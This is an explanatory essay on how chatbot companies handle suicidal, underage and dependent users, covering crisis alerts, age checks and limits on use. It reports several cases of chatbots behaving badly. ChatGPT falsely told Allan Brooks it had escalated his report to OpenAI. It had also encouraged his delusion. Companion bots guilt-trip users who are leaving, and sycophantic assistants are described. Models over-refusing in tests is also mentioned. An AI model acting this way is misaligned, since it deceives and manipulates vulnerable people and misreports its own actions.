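OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. According to figures the complaint takes from the GPT-5 technical report, GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 56% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored 98.6% and 86% respectively. Models also lost marks in the longer tests for faults such as refusing too much or offering resources too insistently, so length accounts for only part of the difference.

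One likely cause is that a model tends to follow the pattern of its earlier replies. Anthropic tested this by having models write the next reply in real conversations that older versions of Claude had begun, in some cases badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with only 36% for Opus 4.1.

A separate classifier is useful here because it takes no part in the conversation. If it scores each message separately, the two-hundredth gets the same scrutiny as the first, however friendly the chat has become. But the scores then don't take earlier messages into account. A sensible design would run the classifier on each message and a more capable model on the whole conversation from time to time, particularly after the classifier has flagged several messages.

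In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. In May 2026, it said that new safety updates had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. A 95% success rate can't rise by half, so the second test was presumably harder, or the 50% refers to something else. The improvement is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rate for that test. Some newer models from several companies still miss warning signs that users scatter through an ordinary chat.

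### Whether scanning is surveillance

To find the 0.15%, a company has to scan everyone's messages. Few people would accept a telephone company that listened to all their calls for signs of despair, even if it meant to help. The company or a government could also change a system built to find suicidal users so that it finds people who mention an abortion or a protest.

Scanning may also discourage the people it is meant to help from speaking openly, and some of them already avoid helplines for fear of the police or a forced hospital stay. According to the American broadcaster NPR, Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She might not have told ChatGPT either if she had expected a stranger to read her messages. But no person read them in time to act on them.

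No one knows how many people would stop confiding if a human might review their conversations. If one in ten of the 1.8 million did, that would be 180,000 people a week, as many as the classifier in the table misses. A company could measure the effect by randomly varying how prominently it tells users about review and comparing how often each group discloses suicidal thoughts.

The telephone comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has to process every message to answer it. If a program scores the message, shows a banner and discards the score, the user is barely more exposed than before. The experiment with the virtual interviewer also suggests that people mind machines less than human listeners, although it didn't test monitoring. Fully automated processing therefore answers much of the objection, but it can't send anyone to help, and no person corrects its mistakes.

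Another option is to run the classifier on the user's phone, so that the score never reaches the company. This adds only limited protection, because the conversation still goes to the company's servers. On-device scanning also rules out human review unless the phone sends an alert. It makes most sense for apps whose chatbot runs on the phone too.

Purpose limits restrict what a company may do with a score. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Anthropic says it doesn't send users' conversations to helplines, and that accepting or ignoring the banner doesn't affect their accounts. These are good rules, but companies can rewrite their own policies, and a buyer may not honour them. Short deletion periods and legal limits on advertising, sale and police access would be harder to undo.

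Automated scoring that leads to a banner or a safer model seems justified for everyone, provided the company tells users about it and soon deletes the scores. Human review is more intrusive, and for adults it should normally depend on consent given before a crisis, perhaps with an exception when someone appears to be in immediate danger. However, a scheme like Trusted Contact will miss many of the most isolated users, who may have nobody to name.

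## Contacting crisis services, relatives or police

A classifier or a reviewer may identify someone as being in danger, but supporting that person face to face requires someone nearby who knows about the danger. The table lists ways a company can involve other people, from those that leave the user most in control to a welfare check, in which police visit a person to see whether they are safe.

| Step | Who decides | What others learn | Consent | How it can fail |
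| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing a helpline number | The user | Nothing | None needed | The user doesn't call |
| Opening a call or text from the chat | The user, with one tap | A phone number and whatever the user says | The tap itself | Nobody answers, or someone in the next room can hear |
| Warm handoff | The user and the service that takes over | Ideally a short summary the user has approved | Given at the time | No trained person is free |
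| Alerting a chosen contact | The company, under rules the user accepted | That suicide came up | Given in advance | The user named nobody, or the contact is asleep |
| Alerting a parent | The company | That the teenager may be in danger | Mostly the parent's | The parent is the source of the danger |
| Asking police for a welfare check | The company, then the police | Name, whereabouts and reason | Usually none | Police can't find the person, or they injure them |

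In the first three steps, no information leaves the chat unless the user agrees, so privacy objections to them are weak. Their effectiveness is less clear.

### Whether crisis lines help

People who call a crisis line usually feel better by the end of the call. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) found that intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call among 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. When the researchers reached 380 of these callers again within about three weeks, 44 (11.6%) said without prompting that the call had stopped them from harming or killing themselves.

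The study had no comparison group, and people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better anyway. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) reports a later trial that partly addresses this problem, in which 17 centres received extra training in random order. Callers who spoke to counsellors with the extra training were more likely to seem less suicidal and more hopeful by the end of the call. The counsellor's approach therefore seems to matter, at least during the call. Nobody has shown how many deaths crisis lines prevent. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and found most of them weak.

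All these callers had decided to call. Someone who taps a button because a chatbot suggested it may be less ready to talk, and so may benefit less. The findings are even less applicable to a chatbot that tries to do the counselling itself.

Most people who see a helpline number don't use it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support service that later tried out GPT-3. The trial tested an online platform for increasing the use of crisis services (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019). Among users whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis, only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services the app suggested. The most common reasons for being reluctant were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

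Some users, chosen at random, got a short automated exchange about what was putting them off using crisis services. Hours later, they were 23% more likely, in relative terms, than the others to report having used one. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, so the true effect could be quite different. Still, the exchange costs almost nothing, and people typing to an app resemble chatbot users more than hotline callers do.

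OpenAI's safety systems lead, Johannes Heidecke, told the newsletter Platformer that the company was exploring ways to make it "low-friction" to message an emergency contact or call a hotline. A one-tap option would save a distressed person from copying out a number, but it would not reassure someone who is afraid of what happens after they make contact.

The most common fear about contacting a crisis line is that the police will come. The 988 Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of its contacts lead to an emergency dispatch, but the risk is much higher for people who say they are about to act. Gould and colleagues' 2016 study of 491 Lifeline calls from people at imminent risk found that counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of them. Trans Lifeline, by contrast, doesn't call the police unless the caller wants it to. OpenAI advises people to check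 each helpline's terms, but hardly anyone in crisis will do that, so the chatbot needs to be able to tell them accurately whether a helpline might send the police.

### Warm handoffs

In a clinic, a warm handoff often means that a doctor walks a patient to a therapist and introduces them. With an electronic referral, the doctor sends a request through a computer system, and the patient meets the therapist later or not at all. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

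The result fits common sense, but other studies are less encouraging. Pace and colleagues' *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments* (2018) found that primary care patients who had been introduced in person were no more likely to attend their first appointment. In both studies, a clinician handed a patient to a colleague. A chatbot would hand a user to a stranger, probably at night, and no published trial seems to have tested that.

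A chatbot could hand a user over to a counsellor by first asking whether they would like to talk to a person now. If they said yes, it would draft two or three sentences about what has happened for the user to correct and approve. The chatbot would keep replying until a counsellor joined by text in the same window. The user wouldn't have to explain everything again, which many people find the worst part of asking for help.

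As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users in danger directly to human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, and that this would take time.

Limited capacity at crisis lines is a large part of the difficulty. The 988 Lifeline handled about 16.5 million calls, texts and chats in its first three years, or roughly 106,000 a week. An estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and if one in ten accepted a handoff to a crisis line, that would be 180,000 people. Only some would go to 988, since they live all over the world. But a company that sent them there without paying for more counsellors would lengthen the wait for everyone, and a person who finally agrees to talk and then waits forty minutes may not agree again.

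Falsely telling a user that their conversation has been passed to someone who can help would be worse than offering no handoff. In 2025 Allan Brooks, who according to Fortune (2025) had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged. When he realised this and wanted to report it, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI and then repeatedly assured him that it had. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that ChatGPT could not do this, which OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, the former employee who analysed the chats. Brooks was able to find out that the claim was false, but a suicidal user who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it.

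### Alerting someone the user chose

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026 for adults with personal accounts. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT must warn the user before a reviewer sees a flagged conversation under this scheme or the contact is notified. If the reviewer agrees that the danger looks serious, the contact receives a short message that says suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

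The alert discloses about as little as it can, but this leaves the contact unsure whether their friend has a suicide plan for tonight or said something bleak a few hours ago. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives decent advice, such as asking directly about suicide, avoiding guilt and offering to call a helpline together. It also tells contacts to call emergency services if they think the person is in immediate danger. A contact who gets the alert at two in the morning, calls and gets no answer could easily decide to do that. Someone who signed up partly to avoid the police might therefore still have to deal with them, and should know about that risk before naming a contact.

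ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can't help people who don't know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee found that she, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it either. When Chatterjee asked about it by voice, ChatGPT first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice mode. In typed chats, ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user who seems suicidal. OpenAI also said adoption was good but gave no figures.

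Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally let all users choose a trusted contact before any emergency. People who had lived through suicidal crises also wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly, when the psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with them. These participants already attend peer support groups, however. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that a chatbot's nudge will persuade people to reach out if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, because people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

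A hypothetical example shows how much enrolment matters. Suppose 5% of the 1.8 million people had named a contact, the system and its reviewers correctly identified 90% of them, and half of their contacts reached them in time. About 40,500 people a week would hear from someone they trust, only about 2% of the total. Better detection could increase that number by at most a ninth, while asking everyone to name a contact at sign-up could multiply it several times. Letting users name a second person, in case the first is asleep, would also help.

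### Alerting a parent

For teenagers, OpenAI leaves the choice about alerts mostly to the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that if reviewers see signs of acute distress on a linked account, the company will contact the parents by email, text and phone alert unless they have opted out. The teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, but OpenAI then notifies the parent. As with Trusted Contact, the parent doesn't see the conversation. OpenAI describes such alerts as rare.

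Alerts to parents may also be slow. According to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*, parents could expect an alert hours after the system flagged a conversation. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, and it is hard to see why a child's case should take longer.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that parents received no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. Reviewers may instead have judged that the new accounts were not genuine, but a real teenager who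 opens an account to confide in someone would look much the same.

The strongest objection to parental alerts is that a parent may be causing the distress. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, and the alert goes to her father. He can work out that she has been talking about him without seeing the transcript. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out for being gay faces a similar risk. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent needs to keep the child safe, but its announcement does not explain what reviewers should do in such cases.

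For most teenagers, a parent is best placed to help because they can stay in the house, call a doctor and lock away anything dangerous. Abandoning alerts to parents would leave these teenagers without that help in order to protect the minority whose parents might abuse or reject them. It would be better for reviewers to check for signs of abuse or rejection before each alert and, if they find any, contact another adult the teenager has named or a child protection service. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for teenagers to choose an emergency contact with their parents' oversight. A violent father could use that oversight to veto the aunt his daughter would choose, so at least some of these choices should be hidden from parents.

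### Police

In August 2025 OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The following month, Sam Altman wrote for OpenAI that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Two weeks later the company was still working out how to do this.

For adults there is no sign of a change. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it notifies police of an imminent and credible risk to others, but that in the most serious self-harm cases ChatGPT directs the user to emergency help. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Most of these cases probably involved threats to other people, because OpenAI's post was about violence. The company gave no breakdown,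 so nobody outside it can check whether any involved suicide.

Police can also send the company emergency requests for user data. OpenAI received 10 in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 for the first half of 2026.

Other chatbot developers appear no more willing to involve the police. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that referred suicide or self-harm cases to law enforcement as of February 2026. Facebook has gone much further with social media posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in one year. He did not say how many of them had been in danger or how the visits ended.

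A welfare check can save someone who is about to attempt suicide and has nobody else to help, but it can also cause serious harm. In *The Washington Post*'s records of fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, about one in five of the people killed showed signs of mental illness. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence.

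Involuntary hospitalisation can also do harm. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy's *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) compared people in a Pennsylvania county whose cases happened to go to doctors who were more or less inclined to hospitalise. Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others wouldn't, involuntary hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The finding doesn't apply to the clearest emergencies, where doctors would agree, but a company reading a transcript would presumably refer many borderline cases.

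Fear of being sent to hospital also stops some people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. About 70% gave practical consequences as a reason, chiefly being sent to hospital against their will. The study was small, and people may fear a chatbot less or more than a therapist. If they reacted similarly, a policy of calling the police would deter many of the disclosures a chatbot depends on.

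Finding the person can also be difficult. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt* asks whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or where the company is based, and notes that the first would require the user's location. An internet address often reveals little more than the city. The number of visits would be another problem. If OpenAI requested a visit to one in a thousand of the 1.8 million people, police around the world would make about 94,000 visits a year, 27 times as many as Facebook reported.

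A narrow exception still seems right for someone who says they are acting now, gives enough detail for police to find them and can't be reached any other way. The company should first call a mobile crisis team of health workers where one is available.

### Whether a company may break a confidence

Defenders of alerts without consent often compare companies to clinicians, who may break confidentiality in an emergency. American health privacy law, for example, lets clinicians warn someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat. But clinicians have usually spoken to the patient and asked follow-up questions, while a company's reviewer has only a transcript and a few minutes. Clinicians can also lose their licence if they behave badly, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians' duty of care comes with enforceable limits on when and how to act.

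The comparison therefore doesn't justify sending police on a reviewer's word, but that doesn't mean the company should stay silent. A neighbour who hears someone say they will die tonight has no training or licence either, and few of us would blame them for calling the person's sister. Some alarms will be false, so poor information is a reason to prefer steps that do little harm when mistaken. An unnecessary check by a friend wastes ten minutes, while one by a police officer may frighten or hurt someone. The law could also require training for reviewers who lack it and impose duties on them.

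Therapists explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, before the patient has said anything they might regret. Chatbot companies could do the same in two sentences at sign-up.

### China's duty to contact someone

China's 2026 measures make alerts compulsory for the companion-like services they cover. When a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. When it detects a threat to life, such as an intention to self-harm or die by suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins. The same duty applies to major financial losses, presumably to address fraud.

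The December 2025 draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The final measures appear to have dropped this, since Latham & Watkins describe only a duty to intervene. The industry had good reason to dislike the requirement. A service the size of ChatGPT would need thousands of staff to comply, and an untrained employee who suddenly joined an intimate conversation could do harm. But no government had come closer to requiring a warm handoff. Without it, the burden falls on relatives, who may not know what to do either.

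The Chinese rule reaches many more people than Trusted Contact, including those who would never have chosen to enrol, but it seems to give them less protection. OpenAI's contact has agreed to the role and learns only that suicide came up, after a person has reviewed the case. The Chinese measures restrict sharing interaction data with third parties unless the user explicitly consents or the law provides otherwise. But Latham & Watkins' summary doesn't specify how much a provider may reveal in an emergency call, and it mentions no human review before the call. Users who don't want the call can give a false number, and those with the most to hide are most likely to do so.

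### What advance consent can settle

Advance consent resolves the complaint about confidentiality, because the user has agreed to the disclosure. It also lets adults choose a friend as their contact instead of a dangerous relative. It should reduce the deterrent effect too, since people who haven't enrolled know the company won't notify a contact. It can do little for children as long as the parent decides, or for people who have nobody to name. Some people with nobody to name might accept a clinic or peer support group, if the company allowed organisations to be contacts.

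The company also decides how firmly advance consent binds a user. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, and ChatGPT warns them before anyone reviews the conversation. The warning gives users a chance to call the contact themselves, but someone determined to die could respond by removing the contact. A 24-hour delay on removals would preserve the choice people made when they were well, but it would also stop a woman from immediately removing a husband who has started hitting her. Immediate removal is probably less harmful, because she may have no other protection, whereas the company still has other ways to reach a suicidal user.

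A company that might call the police about a user should ask for consent to that separately from consent to contact a friend, because a user who agrees to one may not agree to the other. Many users would refuse police contact. The company would then have to decide whether to respect a refusal given a year ago when the user writes that they are about to die. It should make that decision before asking for consent and tell users what it is, because users who learned that the company had overruled their refusal would have little reason to believe its other promises.

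## Limits for minors and for dependent users

Advance consent does little to protect children or people who depend on a chatbot. For both groups, companies and governments also limit the product itself, for instance by blocking romantic role-play or interrupting long sessions. Limits for children work only if companies know which users are children.

### Working out who is a minor

Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age. The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, which barely intrudes on privacy but stops only children who give their real age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, notes that they could easily sign up with a false age.

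A service can also predict age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about among the inputs. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the version for teenagers.

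Neither document gives error rates, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in tests the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases*. The Decoder, a technology news site, pairs this rate with a figure of roughly 100 million under-age users a week, which would put 12 million of them in the adult version. The opposite mistake could affect even more people. If the system mistook 5% of adults for minors (a hypothetical rate), it would have put about 40 million of the roughly 800 million adults then using ChatGPT in the teenagers' version, where they would make up nearly a third of users.

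The system may have changed since those tests. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenagers' version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Test accounts don't closely resemble real teenagers' accounts, so this doesn't show that age prediction never works. Still, a user's statement that they are 13 is good evidence of their age, and OpenAI should act on it.

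Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or a government document. Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving more personal details to correct someone else's mistake. People who dislike having their behaviour analysed must also decide whether to give these details, because OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

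Estimating age from a face is less reliable near a cut-off than its average error suggests. In a trial that the Australian government funded, the best systems were wrong by only 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. But Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) also gives results for seven systems that were supposed to admit people aged 13 and over:

| True age | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly refused |
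| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45% | – |
| 11 | 47% | – |
| 12 | 63% | – |
| 13 | – | 24% |
| 14 | – | 10% |
| 15 | – | 6% |
| 16 | – | 1% |

The Age Check Certification Scheme writes elsewhere that such checks reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds, but these figures contradict that. It also found that systems wrongly admitted more people with darker skin.

A safety margin helps with higher age limits. A service for adults might admit anyone who looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for a document. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the American standards agency tested a stricter check, which passes only people who look at least 25. The best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%. The drawback is that many adults in their early twenties would need a document. A margin is less useful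 for an age limit of 13, because few 13-year-olds have a driving licence to show.

Document checks are probably the most accurate method, although a teenager can borrow an older sister's passport unless the service also compares faces. They are also the most intrusive, since they can tie a legal name to an account that contains conversations about self-harm. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. The users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

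How strict an age check should be depends on what happens to people who fail it. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teenage version loses some violent or sexual fiction until they verify their age, so age prediction is tolerable there. On a service that bans minors, the same mistake could cut an adult off from a companion they talk to every day. Such a service needs a quick appeal, and should try a face check before asking for an identity document.

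### What changes for a minor

The table compares two companies' rules with two laws.

| | Relationships | Time | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT for Teens | No romantic language or role-play; no claims to have feelings | Break reminders; Quiet Hours that parents can set | Can manage some settings and receive alerts, but can't read chats |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Two-hour daily limit before the ban | – |
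| China's 2026 measures | No virtual partners or relatives for any minor | Usage limits and periodic reminders of reality | Can see usage summaries, receive alerts, block characters and limit spending |
| New York's 2026 law | No claims to be a real person, have emotions or have a real relationship with the child | – | – |

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the limits in the first row. The teenagers' version also reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence and extreme dieting. The rule against encouraging emotional dependence is the most ambitious and the hardest to enforce, because friendliness helps make a chatbot pleasant to use. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it like a person.

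Other companies have set different limits for minors. Anthropic said in December 2025 that Claude.ai users had to be 18 or over and that it closed accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. In 2025, Google began letting children under 13 use Gemini through accounts their parents manage. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

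China's measures have the broadest rules. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must take steps to identify minors and offer them only a special minors' mode. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any human-like interaction service, and a child cannot have a virtual boyfriend or mother even with a parent's consent. The ban on virtual relatives presumably also covers a chatbot that imitates a child's dead father. Some bereaved children might find comfort in one, but a provider would have no safe way to end the service.

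The usage summaries are more worrying. It is useful for parents to know that their son spends two hours a night on the app, but a summary that reveals what he talks about carries the same risk as an alert sent to an abusive or rejecting parent. ChatGPT gives parents settings without access to conversations, which seems better, particularly for older teenagers.

New York's governor signed the state's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) reports that chatbots must verify users' ages. The law lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery and encouraging secrecy. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says several of them are broadly worded or undefined. For example,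 the list includes suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with opinions. It is unclear whether a companion may tell a 15-year-old that her poem is good, since that could count as an opinion and, if the poem is bad, as flattery. A cautious company might make its chatbot so cold that teenagers stop using it, which some of the law's supporters might find acceptable.

Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans and age verification in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose says lawmakers are copying approaches that failed with social media, and recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This would preserve useful tools and spare adults age checks. However, parents can only control an app they know about. *What Parents Can See*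 (2026) compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers and found that parents mentioned companion platforms about half as often as teenagers did. Teenagers often wrote about loneliness, but parents rarely mentioned it when describing their children's use. Parents who post on Reddit about their child's chatbot are probably better informed than most, so the real gap may be wider.

### Character.AI's ban and where its users went

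On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It had already tried parental controls and stricter filters. During those four weeks, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then progressively less, and promised them other activities, such as making videos and stories with characters. Fortune (2025) quotes the statement. The company planned to identify minors with its own tool and outside services such as Persona, adding face or document checks if those proved insufficient, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025).

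The ban removed the feature at the centre of the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and it doesn't rely on a filter working at all hours. It also ended a lot of harmless use. In The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), researchers who had studied young users argue that the ban stopped playful and creative experiments along with the dangerous conversations.

A ban may also send teenagers to worse sites. The best evidence is *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), for which The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four developers of small companion sites. After the ban, teenagers on Reddit pleaded for alternatives, and developers went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old.

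These sites are less safe in almost every relevant way. Many require only a ticked box as proof of age. Two of the developers said they could read users' chats, though one of their sites had told users that all conversations were encrypted. The Bureau reviewed dozens of platforms and found characters built around self-harm, including one that sought a suicide partner.

So some teenagers almost certainly moved, but nobody has measured how many. OpenCharacter, another of the sites, claims 100,000 users of all ages. Even if all of them were American teenagers from Character.AI, they would equal only about 5% of its 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors. Many more teenagers may have moved to larger uncensored services.

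The share of teenagers who switch services matters because a ban can do good even if some users end up somewhere worse. Suppose 20% of the banned teenagers move to other services and the rest stop using companions. Counting only harm from the chatbots themselves, the ban backfires if the new services are more than five times as dangerous as the old one. If 60% move, it backfires if they are more than about 1.7 times as dangerous. Surveying the same teenagers about their use before and after a ban would help to measure this share, and researchers could do so with New York's law if they start before January.

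### How dependence develops

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they struggle to cope without it, can't cut down when they want to, or give up sleep, schoolwork or friends for it. Frequent use alone is not dependence, so someone who chats for an hour every evening and sees friends at weekends may be fine.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. They argue that a chatbot comes to feel like a partner in a relationship when it gives replies that fit what the user has just said, remembers their history and has a recognisable personality. The teenagers described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also reported losing sleep and withdrawing from friends. Because the researchers searched for posts about attachment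 and overuse, the study can't show how common dependence is. In a 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, 17% of people aged 18 to 24 said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.

Some design choices plausibly make dependence more likely. Persistent memory saves a lonely person from explaining their life again each night, but it also makes the chatbot harder to leave, since a new one wouldn't know them. A chatbot's flattery makes human friends seem grudging. Paid features give companies a reason to encourage both. The founder of one small site told the Bureau that he had automated emails to users who stopped chatting, with messages like "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

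Chatbots' pleas not to leave are harder to defend. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4% of the chatbots' responses used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though a few extra messages do not amount to dependence. But users who say goodbye have made clear that they want to leave, and a company whose chatbot pressures them to stay can't claim to be serving them.

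Peart and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 people that linked heavier use of a general assistant to loneliness and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not how long people chatted, so this link is only an association. To find out whether chatting makes people lonelier, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by giving some volunteers a daily limit.

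In the three-week experiment with 1,364 adults, a sycophantic assistant came close to rivalling friends and family as a source of advice. The researchers decided who got that assistant, so the result supports a causal claim about design. It is weaker evidence about dependent users and minors, because wanting advice from a chatbot falls well short of being unable to manage without it, and the participants were adults. Still, if three weeks of flattery can have this effect on ordinary adults, a company should be wary of offering years of it to an isolated 14-year-old.

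### Breaks, exits and reminders

The least controversial safeguard is a clear exit. China's measures require a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it from obstructing them by continuing the conversation. This rule doesn't limit what users can do, and a regulator can check compliance by trying to end a few hundred conversations.

Break reminders are also easy to add, but lawmakers disagree about how often they should appear. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use when someone shows signs of dependence. California's companion chatbot law requires one at least every three hours for users the company knows to be minors. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2025 would make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they aren't human, Axios reported. None of these intervals seems to rest on evidence. OpenCharacter's developer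 said his average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site and the top 1% three to four hours, so a two-hour reminder would mainly reach the heaviest users. That is reasonable if the aim is to reduce heavy use, but those users are probably also the quickest to dismiss the reminder.

Blaszczynski and colleagues' *Breaks in Play* (2016) found that making students pause a computer blackjack game increased their craving to continue. Using a chatbot differs from gambling, but a pop-up in the middle of an absorbing story could have the same effect. Waiting for a natural pause in the conversation before suggesting that the user stop would probably work better.

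A session limit is harder to ignore. It would also help keep safeguards from weakening over long conversations, provided the next session starts afresh. Sam Geisler, a lawyer quoted by the Bureau, thinks nobody should be able to have a 24-hour chat. But a limit could take effect just as someone discloses a suicide plan. Quiet Hours raise the same problem, since they protect a teenager's sleep by closing the chatbot at night, when everyone else is asleep. A sensible limit would let a conversation about immediate danger continue while the chatbot urged the user to contact a person, and a locked screen would still show a crisis line. For adults, a limit that the user sets and can change the next day seems fairer than one the company imposes.

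Reminders that the user is talking to a machine are popular with lawmakers but useful only in some cases. They may help someone who is starting to believe that a chatbot is conscious, or a child who isn't sure. Most dependent users already know they are talking to a machine, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, a sense of obligation or grief.

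In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that reminding a lonely person that their one source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial. The concern is plausible, especially when the reminder interrupts a disclosure, because a user who has just written that they have nobody could read it as confirmation.

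The wording and timing could matter a lot. A chatbot might say, "I'm a program, so I can't come and sit with you tonight. Is there someone who could?" This is just as honest as the banner and gives the person something to do. The company could show the standard notice at the start of each session, before the user has said anything painful. A trial could compare the two approaches by asking users the next day how lonely they felt and whether they had contacted anyone.

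### When a companion changes or disappears

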